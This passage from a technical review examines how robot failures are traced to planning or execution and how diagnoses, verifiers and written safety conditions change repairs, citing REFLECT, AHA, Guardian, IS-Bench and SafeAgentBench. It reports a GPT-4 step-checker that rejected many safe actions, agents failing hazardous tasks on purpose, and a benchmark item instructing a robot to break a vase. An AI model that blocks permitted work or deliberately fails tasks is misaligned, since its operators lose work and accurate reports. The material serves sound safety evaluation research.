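Moving the object can separate errors in choosing a target from errors in reaching it, even in a VLA that produces no text. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes a policy that selected the wrong target but still tracked an object after the researchers moved it. The robot was using its camera to guide the motion, so its reaching skill was at least partly working. If the gripper had gone to the object's old position, as in the salad-dressing example, the policy would more likely have been repeating a memorised movement.

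Finding out what the model had computed before the robot moved requires access to the model's internal states. In the same paper, the researchers used a readout of the model's internal activity to identify which task the robot carried out. The readout was right in 34 of 45 cases, compared with 22 when they used only the wording of the instruction. This shows that the information was present in the model, but not that the model used it to choose the motion.

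Activation patching can test that by copying internal activity from a run with one instruction into a run with another and measuring how the output changes. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) applied this method to the action-generating parts of $\pi_{0.5}$ and another VLA, GR00T N1.7. Both were fairly insensitive to rephrased instructions and to instructions that named absent objects, but reacted strongly to empty instructions and changes of direction. A policy might therefore respond to "left" and "right" but be little affected by the name of the object it should move.

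A successful patch doesn't necessarily show that the failure was in planning. If changing one layer makes the robot reach for the mug instead of the bowl, researchers still have to decide whether that layer was choosing the target or already controlling the arm. Engineers set the boundary between planning and execution when they build a separate planner, but a single learned model has no built-in boundary, and training may not have produced one.

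## How a diagnosis changes the correction

A diagnosis is useful to a robot only if it leads to a better repair than the robot would have tried without it. A robot that always retries a failed step will recover from dropping an object once without diagnosing the cause. But if the plan leaves out opening the fridge, the same robot will keep trying and failing to reach the egg inside.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Example |
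|---|---|---|
| The plan lacks a step or has the wrong target | Replan | Add a step that opens the fridge |
| A skill failed once and its precondition still holds | Retry | Grasp the mug again after a slip |
| The arm cannot reach the object from where the base stopped | Reposition | Drive 20 cm closer to the counter |
| A skill misses by the same amount every time | Change its parameters | Lower the gripper by a centimetre |
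| A learned skill fails in many different scenes | Retrain | Collect more demonstrations of grasping mugs |
| The robot lacks some information or ability | Ask a person or another robot | Ask which glasses the user meant |

After an execution failure, the robot may need a few attempts to find out whether the miss was a one-off or happens every time. But those attempts take time, and they may spill the coffee or override a stop that was protecting someone.

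Retraining is probably the worst repair to choose by mistake. Suppose the planner sends the arm to a cup that is glued to a display stand. If engineers add that run to the training data as a failed grasp, they may train the grasping skill to avoid a good movement.

In 2021, Das, Banerjee and Chernova studied how a robot asking for help should explain its failure to people who are not robotics experts. The most helpful explanations included the context of the failure and the robot's earlier actions. Liu and colleagues cite the study as a reason to expect that explanations would also help a language model repair a plan.

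### Choosing a repair while the robot is working

CAPE, the plan-repair system by Raman and colleagues, corrects one unmet precondition at a time. If a robot organising a pantry tries to put away cereal that it isn't holding, the program adds the message "I am not holding cereal" to the unfinished plan, and the language model proposes grabbing the cereal. A second model matches the proposal to the closest skill the robot has, and planning continues from there.

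In the simulated household, CAPE scored 49.63% for correctness, compared with 28.89% for SayCan, an earlier method. SayCan scores each available action by the probability the language model assigns it and by how feasible it is in the current state, then picks the highest-scoring action. Raman and colleagues also report a 76.49% improvement in correctness over SayCan on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm.

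CAPE repairs a failure only by adding steps to the plan, which suits the failures it was built for, those caused by a false precondition. If the robot is holding nothing and stands beside the cereal but still fumbles the box, no precondition is false, so CAPE has no error to report.

He, Wei and colleagues, in *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation*, describe a 2026 system that handles both situations. One language-model agent divides the task among several robots, and each robot has another agent that turns its share into movements. After each operation, a verification agent compares images from before and after. If it detects a failure, it also decides what kind of failure occurred:

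- After an execution error, such as a slipped grasp, the robot works out a corrective sequence by itself and the overall plan stays the same.
- After a feasibility error, such as a plate outside the arm's workspace, the planning agent revises the overall plan and may bring in another robot.
- After an error that no robot can recover from, the system stops.

This system comes close to choosing a repair according to whether the plan or its execution failed. A feasibility error here resembles a planning failure, because the planner gave a robot a step that it could not perform. If the verification agent mistook an unreachable plate for a slipped grasp, the robot would keep correcting its own movements when it needed help from another robot. The opposite mistake would send a second robot across the room for a slip that the first could have corrected itself.

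### What REFLECT's explanations add to a new plan

After REFLECT explains a failure, a language model writes a correction plan that starts from where the failed run ended. The model's prompt contains the original plan, the explanation, the current state of the kitchen and the success condition. Liu and colleagues ran these plans in simulation and counted how often the task succeeded. They repeated the test with weaker explanations and with none. The percentages fit the same totals as before, 43 execution failures and 57 planning failures, so the counts in the table are reconstructed from the percentages and those totals.

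| Explanation in the prompt | Execution failures corrected | Planning failures corrected | Total of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% (18) | 56.1% (32) | 50 |
| From one open question | 60.5% (26) | 64.9% (37) | 63 |
| From subgoal observations only | 51.2% (22) | 75.4% (43) | 65 |
| From a summary written by a language model | 65.1% (28) | 66.7% (38) | 66 |
| From the full REFLECT procedure | 79.1% (34) | 80.7% (46) | 80 |

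Half of the failures needed no explanation, because the language model could compare the current state with the success condition and work out what was left to do. If a pot of water is on one burner and a different burner is turned on, the model can correct this without information about how it happened. An explanation probably helps most when the current state doesn't reveal the obstacle, or when the model would otherwise repeat the original plan.

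The three weaker explanations raised the total to between 63 and 66, and the full procedure raised it to 80. This is good evidence that better explanations lead to better repairs, at least in this simulator. The full procedure exceeded the open question by 17 runs out of 100, which would be unlikely to happen by chance.

An explanation that people accept as correct may still be of little use for repair, so a high explanation score can't replace a test of the repair. When REFLECT used only the observations from the end of each subgoal, raters accepted its explanations for 33 execution failures, but the robot recovered from only 22. With one open question, raters accepted 20 explanations and the robot recovered from 26. An explanation that the pot was not in the gripper may be true but add nothing that the planner couldn't read from the current state.

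Successful correction also depends on which language model writes the new plan. With GPT-3.5, only 30.4% of execution failures and 40.7% of planning failures were successfully corrected. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to worse explanations and partly to GPT-3.5 planning less well even when the explanation was right.

REFLECT always corrects a failure with a new plan, whether it traces the failure to planning or to execution. The language model may choose only from the robot's fixed list of actions, so it can't specify a firmer grip or a slower drive. After the robot dropped the pot, a sensible new plan would be to fetch the pot, refill it and carry it to the stove again, using the same skill that dropped it.

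This works if the drop was a one-off. Liu and colleagues inserted the simulated failures by hand, so the underlying skills presumably worked when the robot used them again. A real robot with a weak gripper might drop the second pot as well. The label "execution failure" would then be correct, but the resulting repair would not fix the faulty skill.

### Three uses of AHA's feedback

Duan and colleagues put AHA into three existing systems and compared it with a GPT-4 model in the same role. The average gain with AHA was 21.4 percentage points, but the systems used its output in very different ways.

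The biggest change to a skill came in reward design, using a method called Eureka. A language model writes a reward function, a program that scores how well a simulated robot is doing, and a policy trains to maximise that score. The language model normally revises the function using training statistics. Duan and colleagues added an explanation, written by either AHA or GPT-4o, of what went wrong when the trained policy attempted the task. Each setup started with one reward function and allowed two sessions to revise it. Across five tasks, policies trained with AHA's feedback had a success rate 22.34 percentage points higher than those trained with GPT-4o's.

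This repair retrains the robot with a reward revised in response to the explanation, so the robot ends up with a different skill. Using AHA didn't require deciding whether a planner was at fault, because the method was aimed from the start at faults in the policy and its reward.

The next test used PRoC3S, a system for task and motion planning, which means choosing the steps of a task together with physically possible movements. A language model writes a program that generates candidate plans, and the system tries up to 100 of them in a simulator before the real robot moves. If none works, the language model receives information about the failures and writes a new program. The original version checks for a fixed set of problems, such as collisions and positions the arm can't reach.

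Duan and colleagues used a VLM both to explain failed simulated runs to the language model, based on images of those runs, and to make the final check against the user's goal. If the VLM answered "No" at the final check, another plan followed. With at most three rounds of feedback, the version using AHA as the VLM succeeded 36.7 percentage points more often than the version using GPT-4o. The difference is large, but the test was small, with 11 more successes in 30 trials across three tasks of ten trials each. The gain could have come from better explanations, a better final check, or both.

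In the remaining system, Manipulate-Anything, AHA replaced GPT-4V as the checker that decides whether to go on to the next subtask or repeat the last one. Only AHA's verdict affected what the robot did next. The average gain was 5% over four tasks with 25 episodes each, or about five more successes in 100 episodes, which could easily be chance.

All three comparisons suggest that AHA's feedback was more useful than GPT-4's. None included a system without such feedback, so they don't show how much either source added. They also don't test stage attribution, because neither AHA's explanations nor its verdicts had to specify whether the plan or a skill caused the failure.

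### Guardian and the cost of a false alarm

Pacaud and colleagues ran 3D-LOTUS++, the system that produced UR5-Fail's execution failures, both without a verifier and with a model that checked the plan and every completed subtask. After a rejection, the system replanned or repeated the movement, up to three times, using the verifier's reasoning as a hint.

Over ten simulated tasks with 100 episodes each, average success was 45% without a verifier. Using InternVL3-8B, the general-purpose model on which Guardian is based, as the verifier raised it to 49%, and training that model on the failure data raised it to 51%. Guardian, which also writes out its reasoning, reached 54%. So four of the nine percentage points gained came from adding a verifier with no special training in robot failures.

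The gain varied a lot between tasks. Sliding a block to a target rose from 7% to 31%, and opening the top drawer from 54% to 75%. Lifting a red duck rose only from 38% to 42%. If each attempt at the duck had an independent 38% chance, and the verifier caught every failure, an initial attempt and three retries would succeed

$$1 - (1 - 0.38)^4 \approx 85\%$$

of the time. The actual result was less than half of that. Guardian may have missed some failures, and the duck may have rolled out of reach, but it also seems likely that the policy kept making the same mistake. A retry is a poor repair for a skill that fails in the same way each time.

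On a real arm, Pacaud and colleagues ran 20 trials of each task under normal conditions and another 20 in which a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one. The table gives the number of successes.

| Verifier | Food in box: normal / disturbed | Fruit on plates: normal / disturbed | Stacking cups: normal / disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 / 4 | 10 / 3 | 9 / 2 |
| General-purpose model, untrained on failures | 12 / 10 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 6 |
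| Same model after training, without reasoning | 17 / 13 | 14 / 12 | 10 / 8 |
| Guardian | 18 / 15 | 14 / 12 | 12 / 11 |

Across the three tasks, Guardian raised the number of successes from 34 to 44 out of 60 under normal conditions and from 9 to 38 when people interfered. The second gain is much larger because the robot without a verifier had no good way to notice that someone had moved the food. Detecting the change may have been most of what the robot needed to handle these disturbances.

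The untrained verifier raised the total under disturbance from nine to 25, but under normal conditions the total fell from 34 to 28, with losses on all three tasks. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the losses to the verifier's poor ability to distinguish success from failure. A drop of six out of 60 could be chance, but a bad verifier could also cause it. If the verifier rejects a step when the cup is already in place, the robot reaches for the stack again and may knock it over.

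A simple model shows why the same verifier can help in one setting and do harm in another. Let $p$ be the chance that a step succeeds without help, $f$ the chance of a false alarm after a success, and $d$ the chance that the unnecessary repair ruins that success. Let $c$ be the chance of catching a real failure, and $r$ the chance that the repair then works. The verifier changes the step's success rate by

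$$\Delta = (1-p)\,c\,r - p\,f\,d$$

As an invented example, suppose a verifier catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm after 20% of successes. Suppose also that half of the repairs to failed steps work, and half of the unnecessary repairs do damage. If 90% of steps would have succeeded without repair, the repairs save four steps in 100 and ruin nine. If only 50% would have succeeded, they save 20 and ruin five. This fits the pattern in the table. A reliable robot needs a verifier with very few false alarms, or a way to make unnecessary repairs harmless, such as taking another look before moving.

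### A repair for each stage

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* started from failures that reviewers had traced to planning, base positioning or manipulation. The researchers left the robot's learned skills unchanged and built four aids for the weak points they had found.

For planning, a model looks up a demonstration of a similar task and turns it into a "skill card" with the goal, the order of the subtasks, a few pictures and the signs that the task is complete. The planner reads the card before choosing each step. The planner also has a visual memory. To find where a basket last appeared, for example, it can retrieve the 16 most relevant earlier camera images.

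To position its base, the robot measures the distance to its target before manipulating anything. A target within 75 cm counts as reachable. Between 75 cm and one metre, the base may shift by up to 25 cm without turning. Beyond a metre, the robot chooses a new place to stand and plans a route there around the obstacles it can see. The check uses distance alone, so it can approve a position where the arm's joints or a cupboard door would still prevent the grasp.

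For manipulation, the robot estimates the target's position from depth readings and moves the gripper by up to 30 cm to correct its aim. It then hands control back to the learned skill.

The researchers added the aids in this order and repeated the same 100 simulated runs each time. A run is "matching" in the table if it had failed in the stage the new aid was designed for and succeeded once that aid was added.

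| Aid added | Success rate | Runs gained | Runs lost | Matching runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill cards | 19% to 25% | 8 | 2 | 5 of 8 |
| Visual memory | 25% to 29% | 7 | 3 | 4 of 7 |
| Base adjustment | 29% to 40% | 15 | 4 | 11 of 15 |
| Gripper adjustment | 40% to 47% | 10 | 3 | 9 of 10 |

The full rise from 19% to 47% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same is true of the rise from 18% to 49% on new runs of the same tasks with different room layouts and object positions. Of the four additions, only base adjustment had a clear effect by itself ($p = 0.019$). The other three fit the overall pattern, but each could be noise.

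*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* also reports gains outside that simulator. Success rose from 14% to 37% on five tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, another set of simulated household activities. On a real two-armed robot, it rose from 5 to 13 out of 20 attempts, with similar gains in moving a storage box and in serving a meal.

As the early stages improved, more of the remaining failures occurred in manipulation. The next table shows each of the 100 runs from the original robot to the finished one.

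| Result with the original robot | Success | Planning failure | Base or navigation failure | Manipulation failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (19) | 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Planning failure (17) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Base or navigation failure (21) | 12 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Manipulation failure (43) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| **Finished robot, total** | **47** | **1** | **5** | **47** |

Planning failures fell from 17 to one, and base and navigation failures fell from 21 to five. Manipulation failures rose from 43 to 47, but this doesn't mean the gripper aid made things worse. Counting only manipulation failures hides the improvement, because nine of the original 43 runs now succeeded and 12 of the 47 had previously failed at an earlier stage.

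Within manipulation, the aid seems to have reduced the errors it was designed for, with misaligned or empty grasps falling from ten to three. Most of the remaining errors were objects put down in the wrong place, objects dropped on the way, and collisions that disturbed the scene. Moving the gripper to a better starting position does little to stop an object from slipping while the robot carries it.

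The largest category of failures isn't always the best one to repair first. Manipulation accounted for more than half of the original failures, but the finished robot recovered only 21% of those runs, compared with 53% of the planning failures and 57% of the base and navigation failures. A short drive towards the counter is easier to add than a reliable grip. Before choosing what to work on, engineers need to estimate both the share of failures that each stage causes and how many of them a feasible repair would fix.

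Xiaomi Robotics 1, a single learned model with no separate planner, did almost as well as the repaired robot without this diagnosis. It scored 44% on the development runs and 45% on the new ones, compared with 47% and 49% for the repaired robot. The advantage of the repairs is that they raised the score of an existing set of skills from 19% to 47% without retraining them.

### Does naming the stage help?

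When a robot receives a diagnosis, it usually gets another attempt, more information about the scene, a description of the error, and perhaps the name of the stage at fault. Any of these could raise its success rate.

Raman and colleagues designed their experiment to separate some of these effects. Their error messages have three levels of detail. The shortest says only that the task failed. The next adds the action and the object, as in "I cannot pick up the drink", and the most detailed adds the unmet precondition. A fourth version gives no message and tries the language model's next-best actions until one is possible. If a detailed message beats that version, extra attempts alone can't explain the gain. If it also beats the bare report of failure, the content of the message must have helped. But all of these errors are unmet preconditions, so the experiment holds the type of failure constant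 and can't measure the value of naming the stage.

REFLECT's comparison of the open question with the full procedure comes closer to isolating the effect of the diagnosis. Both give the planner an explanation, but only the full procedure first decides whether the failure lies in execution or planning. The full procedure also finds the first unmet subgoal and gives the language model different evidence for each kind of failure, so the 17 extra corrections are the combined effect of all three differences. The prompt for the new plan has no field for the failure stage, so the stage can affect the repair only through the wording of the explanation.

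Two smaller experiments in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* better isolate the value of information. One removed the distance check but left the robot able to reposition itself. Success fell from 47% to 36%, almost as low as the 35% it reached with no base adjustment at all. Repositioning therefore helped very little unless the robot also had a test for when to do it. The 11-point difference was statistically significant, and it is probably the clearest evidence in these studies that a diagnosis makes a repair more effective than it would be alone.

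The other experiment tested visual memory. Without it, the robot succeeded in 41% of runs. When the planner received 16 evenly spaced images from earlier in the run at every turn, success was 40%, and with 32 images it was 35%. When the planner instead retrieved the 16 most relevant images on demand, success was 47%. Adding images alone didn't help, and choosing relevant ones seems to have mattered, though the difference between 40% and 47% is small enough to be chance.

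Neither experiment gave the robot a stage label. The distance check determines only whether the arm is close enough to the target, and if it isn't, the robot drives closer. A label such as "execution failure" would not have specified that movement. This suggests that a specific diagnosis is more useful to the robot than the name of the stage, which may be more useful to engineers deciding which part of the system to work on. The researchers used their stage labels this way when they chose the four aids.

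The matching runs add to the earlier evidence that these labels were mostly right, but less than they appear to. The planning aids, which came first, had already removed many of the planning failures, so fewer were left for the later aids to recover.

A direct test would take failures whose stage is known and rerun each task under four conditions. The robot would try again with no explanation, with an explanation that doesn't mention the stage, with that explanation plus the correct stage, and with that explanation plus the wrong stage. If adding the correct stage raised the success rate above that of the explanation alone, naming the stage would be useful in itself. If adding the wrong stage lowered it, the size of the drop would show how much an attribution error hurts the correction.

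Such a test would need more runs than most of these studies had. With separate groups of runs, it would take about 290 runs in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%. Using the same failures in every condition, as a simulator allows, would reduce that number, but three tasks with ten trials each would still be far too few.

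## Harmful outcomes that pass every check

Every repair in the last section began after a robot failed at a step or a whole task. But a robot can complete every step as intended and still hurt someone.

RoboFail includes a simulated task called "serve warm water", which succeeds if the robot heats a mug of water in the microwave and serves it on the dining table. Suppose a parent asks a household robot for a hot drink. The robot heats the water, carries the mug without spilling and sets it down near the edge of the dining table, where a toddler is standing. The toddler pulls the mug over and the water scalds him.

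This is a value-relevant error, meaning an outcome that the people affected would object to, whether or not the robot met its success condition. The parent would probably object to the mug's position even if the toddler never touched it. Under the earlier definitions, this is not a planning or execution failure, because the plan met the success condition and each skill had its specified effect.

### Why a diagnosis may never start

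The argument that stage attribution misses such errors has three premises:

1. An automatic diagnosis starts from an unmet subgoal or success condition.
2. Subgoals and success conditions describe what somebody asked the robot to do.
3. Some harmful outcomes leave all of these conditions satisfied.

If all three are true, these outcomes aren't counted as failures, so no program determines whether the plan or a skill caused them.

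The published systems start a diagnosis from a failed check. REFLECT looks for an unmet subgoal and AHA for an unsuccessful subtask, and none of AHA's seven failure modes is about harm. A harmful outcome that passes every check therefore would not trigger an automatic diagnosis, although a person could still start one by complaining.

RoboFail's success conditions closely follow the request. Five of the 21 end with a stove burner turned on, and none of the five requires turning it off later. For the task "heat pot", an empty pot on a lit burner would count as a success.

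Sometimes the request itself is harmful. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated household tasks, includes the instruction "Break the Vase", with a broken vase as the goal condition. A robot passes this check by smashing the vase and fails it by refusing.

### If the parent reports the scald

Suppose the parent complains and an engineer runs REFLECT on the recording. None of the studies discussed here tried this, so the result described here is inferred from the published prompts. The verifier should output "Yes" for every subgoal, which leads to planning analysis. In the prompt for that step, the success condition is fixed and the question is what was wrong with the plan.

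But the final state satisfies the condition. The model could invent a fault or answer that the robot did not fail. It might mention the toddler without being asked, but nothing in the prompt directs it to consider whether the success condition was a good one.

The prompt for a correction plan has the same limitation, so a new plan could put the mug back in the same place and still satisfy the success condition.

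AHA's training data can have a similar gap. Suppose FailGen alters a motion so that the robot knocks a glass off the table but still puts the cube in the drawer. The run would pass the simulator's success check, so FailGen would not use it as an example of failure.

### Damage that drops out of the record

REFLECT might also omit the toddler from its text, because its scene graph leaves out anything unrelated to the objects in the plan. The plan for the hot drink mentions objects such as the mug, the microwave and the table, so the toddler appears only if the detector recognises him and he has a listed spatial relation to one of these objects.

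The person could easily have no spatial relation to any object. If he is leaning against the table, he is too close to it for any relation except "inside" or "on top of", and neither applies. If the mug is 30 cm away from him on a diagonal, he may be too far away to count as "near" it and not far enough to one side to count as "on the left" or "on the right". The text could then never mention him, even if the camera had a clear view of him throughout the run.

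The text would also omit the heat. Liu and colleagues list the possible states of a simulated mug as filled, empty, broken, dirty and clean, none of which describes temperature.

Damage further away is even easier to miss. If the robot's elbow knocks a vase off a shelf on the way to the table, the vase is not in the plan and may land far from any object that is. REFLECT might still record the crash, because it labels sounds whether or not they involve objects in the plan. But the verifier checks only the subgoal, and planning analysis does not use the history, so the label "something drops" could be in the record without affecting any answer.

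Leaving out unrelated objects is a reasonable choice for a program that explains failed tasks. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often gave the wrong time for a failure because it was bad at handling irrelevant information in the summary. Adding every object in the room could make ordinary diagnoses worse.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a safety test for planners in simulated homes, provides indirect evidence that the description of a scene affects which hazards a model detects. Marking the visible objects with boxes raised the share of hazards that the planners named before acting by an average of 13.5 points. When the planners instead received captions they had written themselves, most named fewer hazards. The experiment concerned planning rather than diagnosis, but it suggests that a general written description can be a poor substitute for information about particular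 objects.

### When a protective stop looks like a failed step

Suppose the toddler runs in front of the robot while it is carrying the mug, and the robot stops. The parent would want it to stop, but the subgoal "put mug on dining table" is unmet. REFLECT's verifier would output "No", and the program would start execution analysis with a prompt stating that a failure has occurred.

If the text omits the toddler, it describes a robot that stopped with a mug in its gripper, and the obvious correction is to continue. A system that automatically repeats failed steps, as 3D-LOTUS++ did up to three times, might keep moving the robot toward the child. This too is an inference, since none of the studies tested a diagnostic system on a protective stop.

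Better skill descriptions would help. If the driving skill requires the path to stay clear of people while it runs, the toddler's arrival makes that precondition false, and the stop no longer counts as an execution failure. The robot also has to record why it stopped. Otherwise a program reading the log can't distinguish a stop for a child from one caused by a jammed wheel.

Some newer robots use a single model both to track progress and to stop for people. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that plans a robot's steps and hands the movements to a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The planner halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. It also estimates how far a task has progressed, in five bands, so that the robot can retry failed steps. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time. Because the planner triggers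 the halt, it can use the reason for the halt when choosing the next step. A separate safety controller that cuts power to the arm might not pass that reason to the planner.

Refusals cause the same confusion, because an intact vase could mean that the robot declined to break it or that it tried and missed. Yin and colleagues estimate how often agents fail on purpose by comparing hazardous tasks with safe ones of similar length. Let $\theta$ be the share of safe tasks that an agent completes, leaving out any it refuses, and $\alpha$ the chance that it recognises the danger in a hazardous task it hasn't refused. If it then fails deliberately whenever it recognises the danger, it completes a share $\theta(1-\alpha)$ of those tasks, and the rate of deliberate failure is

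$$\theta - \theta(1-\alpha) = \theta\alpha$$

For example, an agent that completes 70% of safe tasks and 50% of hazardous ones would have a deliberate failure rate of 20%. For all nine agents in the study, each using GPT-4, poor planning explained more of the uncompleted hazardous tasks than refusal or deliberate failure did. The estimate depends on the two sets of tasks being equally difficult. It is also an average, so it can't be used to identify why an agent failed a particular task.

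### Writing the harms into the conditions

The best reply to the argument is that designers can add harms to the list of checks. If the success condition for serving a drink includes "no hot liquid within a child's reach", the mug at the edge of the table violates it. The scald then follows from an ordinary failure, and an engineer can ask whether the plan or the placing skill was at fault.

*IS-Bench* has 161 household scenarios containing 388 safety risks, and it scores task completion separately from safety. A run counts as a safe success only if the final state meets the task's goal and the robot satisfied every safety condition that its actions triggered.

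Each condition must hold at a particular time. About a quarter apply before a risky step, such as clearing flammable objects away before turning on a burner, and the rest apply afterwards, such as turning the burner off. Timing matters because a robot can put an apple on a dirty plate and wipe the plate later. The final scene would look clean even though the apple had touched the dirt. REFLECT's planning analysis could miss this even if its success condition required a clean plate.

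The table gives task success followed by safe success, under three kinds of prompt.

| Model | General reminder about safety | Told to identify risks first | Given the exact safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% / 33.8% | 53.8% / 33.8% | 76.3% / 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% / 42.5% | 75.0% / 52.5% | 66.3% / 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% / 38.8% | 56.3% / 33.8% | 83.8% / 66.3% |

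GPT-4o, given only a general reminder, violated at least one safety condition in 58% of the tasks it completed. This is good evidence that a planner can often meet a success condition unsafely, at least in scenarios built to contain hazards. The share would presumably be lower in ordinary kitchens. The percentages are all consistent with a total of 80 scenarios, so these three models may have run on only half of the benchmark.

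Writing the conditions out doubled GPT-4o's safe successes, and only about 11% of its completed tasks still broke a condition. Telling it to look for risks itself did not raise its safe success rate, and it completed far fewer tasks. Written conditions therefore work well for harms that somebody has already identified. All three models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may need less help.

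SafeAgentBench found the same gap in 50 longer tasks, such as cooking a potato and then watering a plant, where the robot must turn the burner off within two steps of turning it on. KARMA, an agent with a memory module, completed 81% of these tasks, including 11% unsafely. Another agent, MAP, completed 48%, and more than half of those completions were unsafe. GPT-4 judged the outcomes by reading the plans and agreed with human raters about 91% of the time.

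### Are the hazards in the plan or in the motion?

*SafeAgentBench* and *IS-Bench* mainly test planning. *SafeAgentBench* uses a scripted controller to carry out 17 kinds of action, and *IS-Bench* uses 18 predefined skills. The typical hazard is a missing step, a step in the wrong order or a dangerous instruction that the planner accepts. These tests would miss a robot swinging a hot mug too fast or gripping a knife badly. *IS-Bench* includes a principle about handling glass without excessive force, but it doesn't check whether the robot follows it during execution, because force is hard to express as a symbolic condition.

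Harm can still arise during execution. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) warns that a harmlessly worded instruction might cause a torque overload in a robot's arm, leading to severe physical accidents if the hardware's own protections fail.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark to test decisions closer to a robot's movement. In one of the benchmark's three parts, a model receives an image and a rule about the robot's body, such as a weight limit for each arm, and must point to objects the robot may handle. In 164 such cases, the models pointed to something forbidden between 38.6% and 75% of the time. Rules about the shape and type of gripper caused the most errors. Choosing what to grasp and where is a step between a written plan and a movement, but no robot carried out the choices.

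The other two parts test judgement about risks to people, using 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos based on injury reports from American emergency departments. Given a written scenario, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best models scored only 74% on judging how a proposed action would affect the risk. With video in place of text, accuracy at recognising risks fell by 27 percentage points for Claude and 40 for GPT-5. A model might therefore recognise from a written description that hot coffee is dangerous near a small child, but miss the danger when the child appears at the edge of the camera's view.

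The most recent version, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing a working robot. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls involving a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes another benchmark, which has 1,350 hazardous tasks and scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many agents perceived a hazard but did not plan or act safely. Lu, Chen and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that the main obstacle is noticing the risk, since GPT-4o satisfied 91% of the triggered conditions once it was given them. Both results may be right, because an agent that recognises a dangerous request must still decide whether to refuse it, whereas in *IS-Bench* the request is innocent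 and the planner only has to add a precaution.

Either the plan or its execution could have caused the scald. The step "put mug on dining table" doesn't specify a spot, so the placing skill may have chosen the edge. If the middle of the table was out of the toddler's reach, a better placing skill would have prevented the injury. If he could climb onto a chair and reach the whole table, the plan should have ended differently, such as by handing the mug to the parent. As with the two stove burners, an engineer can't assign the error until somebody decides which component should choose the position.

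### What the lists still leave out

*IS-Bench* uses 30 safety principles, and none addresses the danger to the toddler. Two concern hot liquids. The robot should let them cool before putting the container on a wooden or plastic surface, to prevent fire, and before putting it in the refrigerator, where uneven heating could break it. Following the first would have protected the toddler, but only by accident, and the parent's drink would have been lukewarm. Another principle, to put fragile objects on low surfaces so that they can't fall and injure anyone, would make a mug of hot water more dangerous.

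These principles came from risks that GPT-4o proposed for each scene, after the researchers removed any that were very rare or hard to simulate. They check nine of the remaining 30 principles, including keeping sharp objects away from people, only by whether a model mentions them before planning. The simulated homes also change only through the robot's actions, so nobody can walk up to the table after the robot has left. In a real home, "no child within reach" could be true when the robot lets go of the mug but false a minute later, after the task and its checks have ended.

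A condition is also useless if the system can't represent the state it refers to. AI2-THOR, the simulator used in both RoboFail and SafeAgentBench, has no "wet" state, so it couldn't check a rule against pouring water on a laptop. This is one reason Yin and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the written plans.

Injury reports include rarer accidents, such as a three-year-old with his grandmother's pill in his mouth, but they cover only harms that send people to hospital. Jindal and colleagues also removed written scenarios on which their five raters disagreed too much, which makes the answers more reliable but leaves out cases where people differ on what is acceptable. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) criticises current safety standards as too focused on hardware and argues for including psychological and social harms. For example, a robot told to clear the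 table might throw away a child's unfinished drawing. The table would be clear and nobody would be injured, but the child would be upset.

Broader rules might cover more of these cases. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, explores written "constitutions" for robots and ways to amend them automatically. It reports that the amendments can bring a robot's rules into closer agreement with the benchmark. A rule such as "do not put people at risk" would apply to the mug even if no one had anticipated a toddler. But a program can't check this rule the way it checks whether a burner is off. A model has to assess each situation, and a model that missed a hazard while planning could miss it again while checking.

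Yin and colleagues tried a check of this kind, in which GPT-4 inspected every planned step and stopped the robot if a step seemed unsafe. It blocked some hazardous actions, but it also rejected many safe ones and barely helped on the longer tasks. One likely reason is that it judged steps one at a time. Turning on a burner is a normal part of cooking, and the plan was dangerous because it left out a later step.

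## When a harmful act is blamed on the wrong source

A complaint can alert an engineer to a harm that every automatic check missed. The engineer still has to find the cause, which may be neither planning nor execution.

Suppose a household robot fetches kitchen knives, and on every trip it carries the knife blade-first past the people in the room. The written plan is to pick up the knife, drive to the dining table and put the knife down, and the robot completes all three steps. After someone complains, the engineer can think of four explanations:

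- The planner omitted a step. Its standing instructions include a rule about sharp objects, but it never wrote a step for turning the blade away.
- The carrying skill turned the wrist badly. Its description requires the blade to point backwards, and it got the angle wrong.
- The instruction left the preference unstated. Neither the request nor the standing instructions mentioned which way a blade should point.
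- Training rewarded speed over care. The quickest way to pick up and carry a knife leaves the blade in front, and nothing in the reward counted against that.

### Evidence that fits several explanations

A video of the robot is consistent with all four explanations. The repetition makes a one-off slip unlikely, but a miscalibrated wrist can produce the same angle as reliably as a badly chosen reward. The written plan has no step for turning the blade, but that step could be missing because the planner ignored the rule, because nobody stated the preference, or because training favoured short plans. Joint readings might confirm that the wrist reached the angle the skill commanded, which would rule out the motor. Even then, a learned skill can command a bad angle because it had too few examples or because that angle was the fastest.

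*WorldFailBench* similarly warns that its labels do not establish what inside the policy caused the robot's behaviour. Its annotators sort failures into planning and execution by what the robot visibly did.

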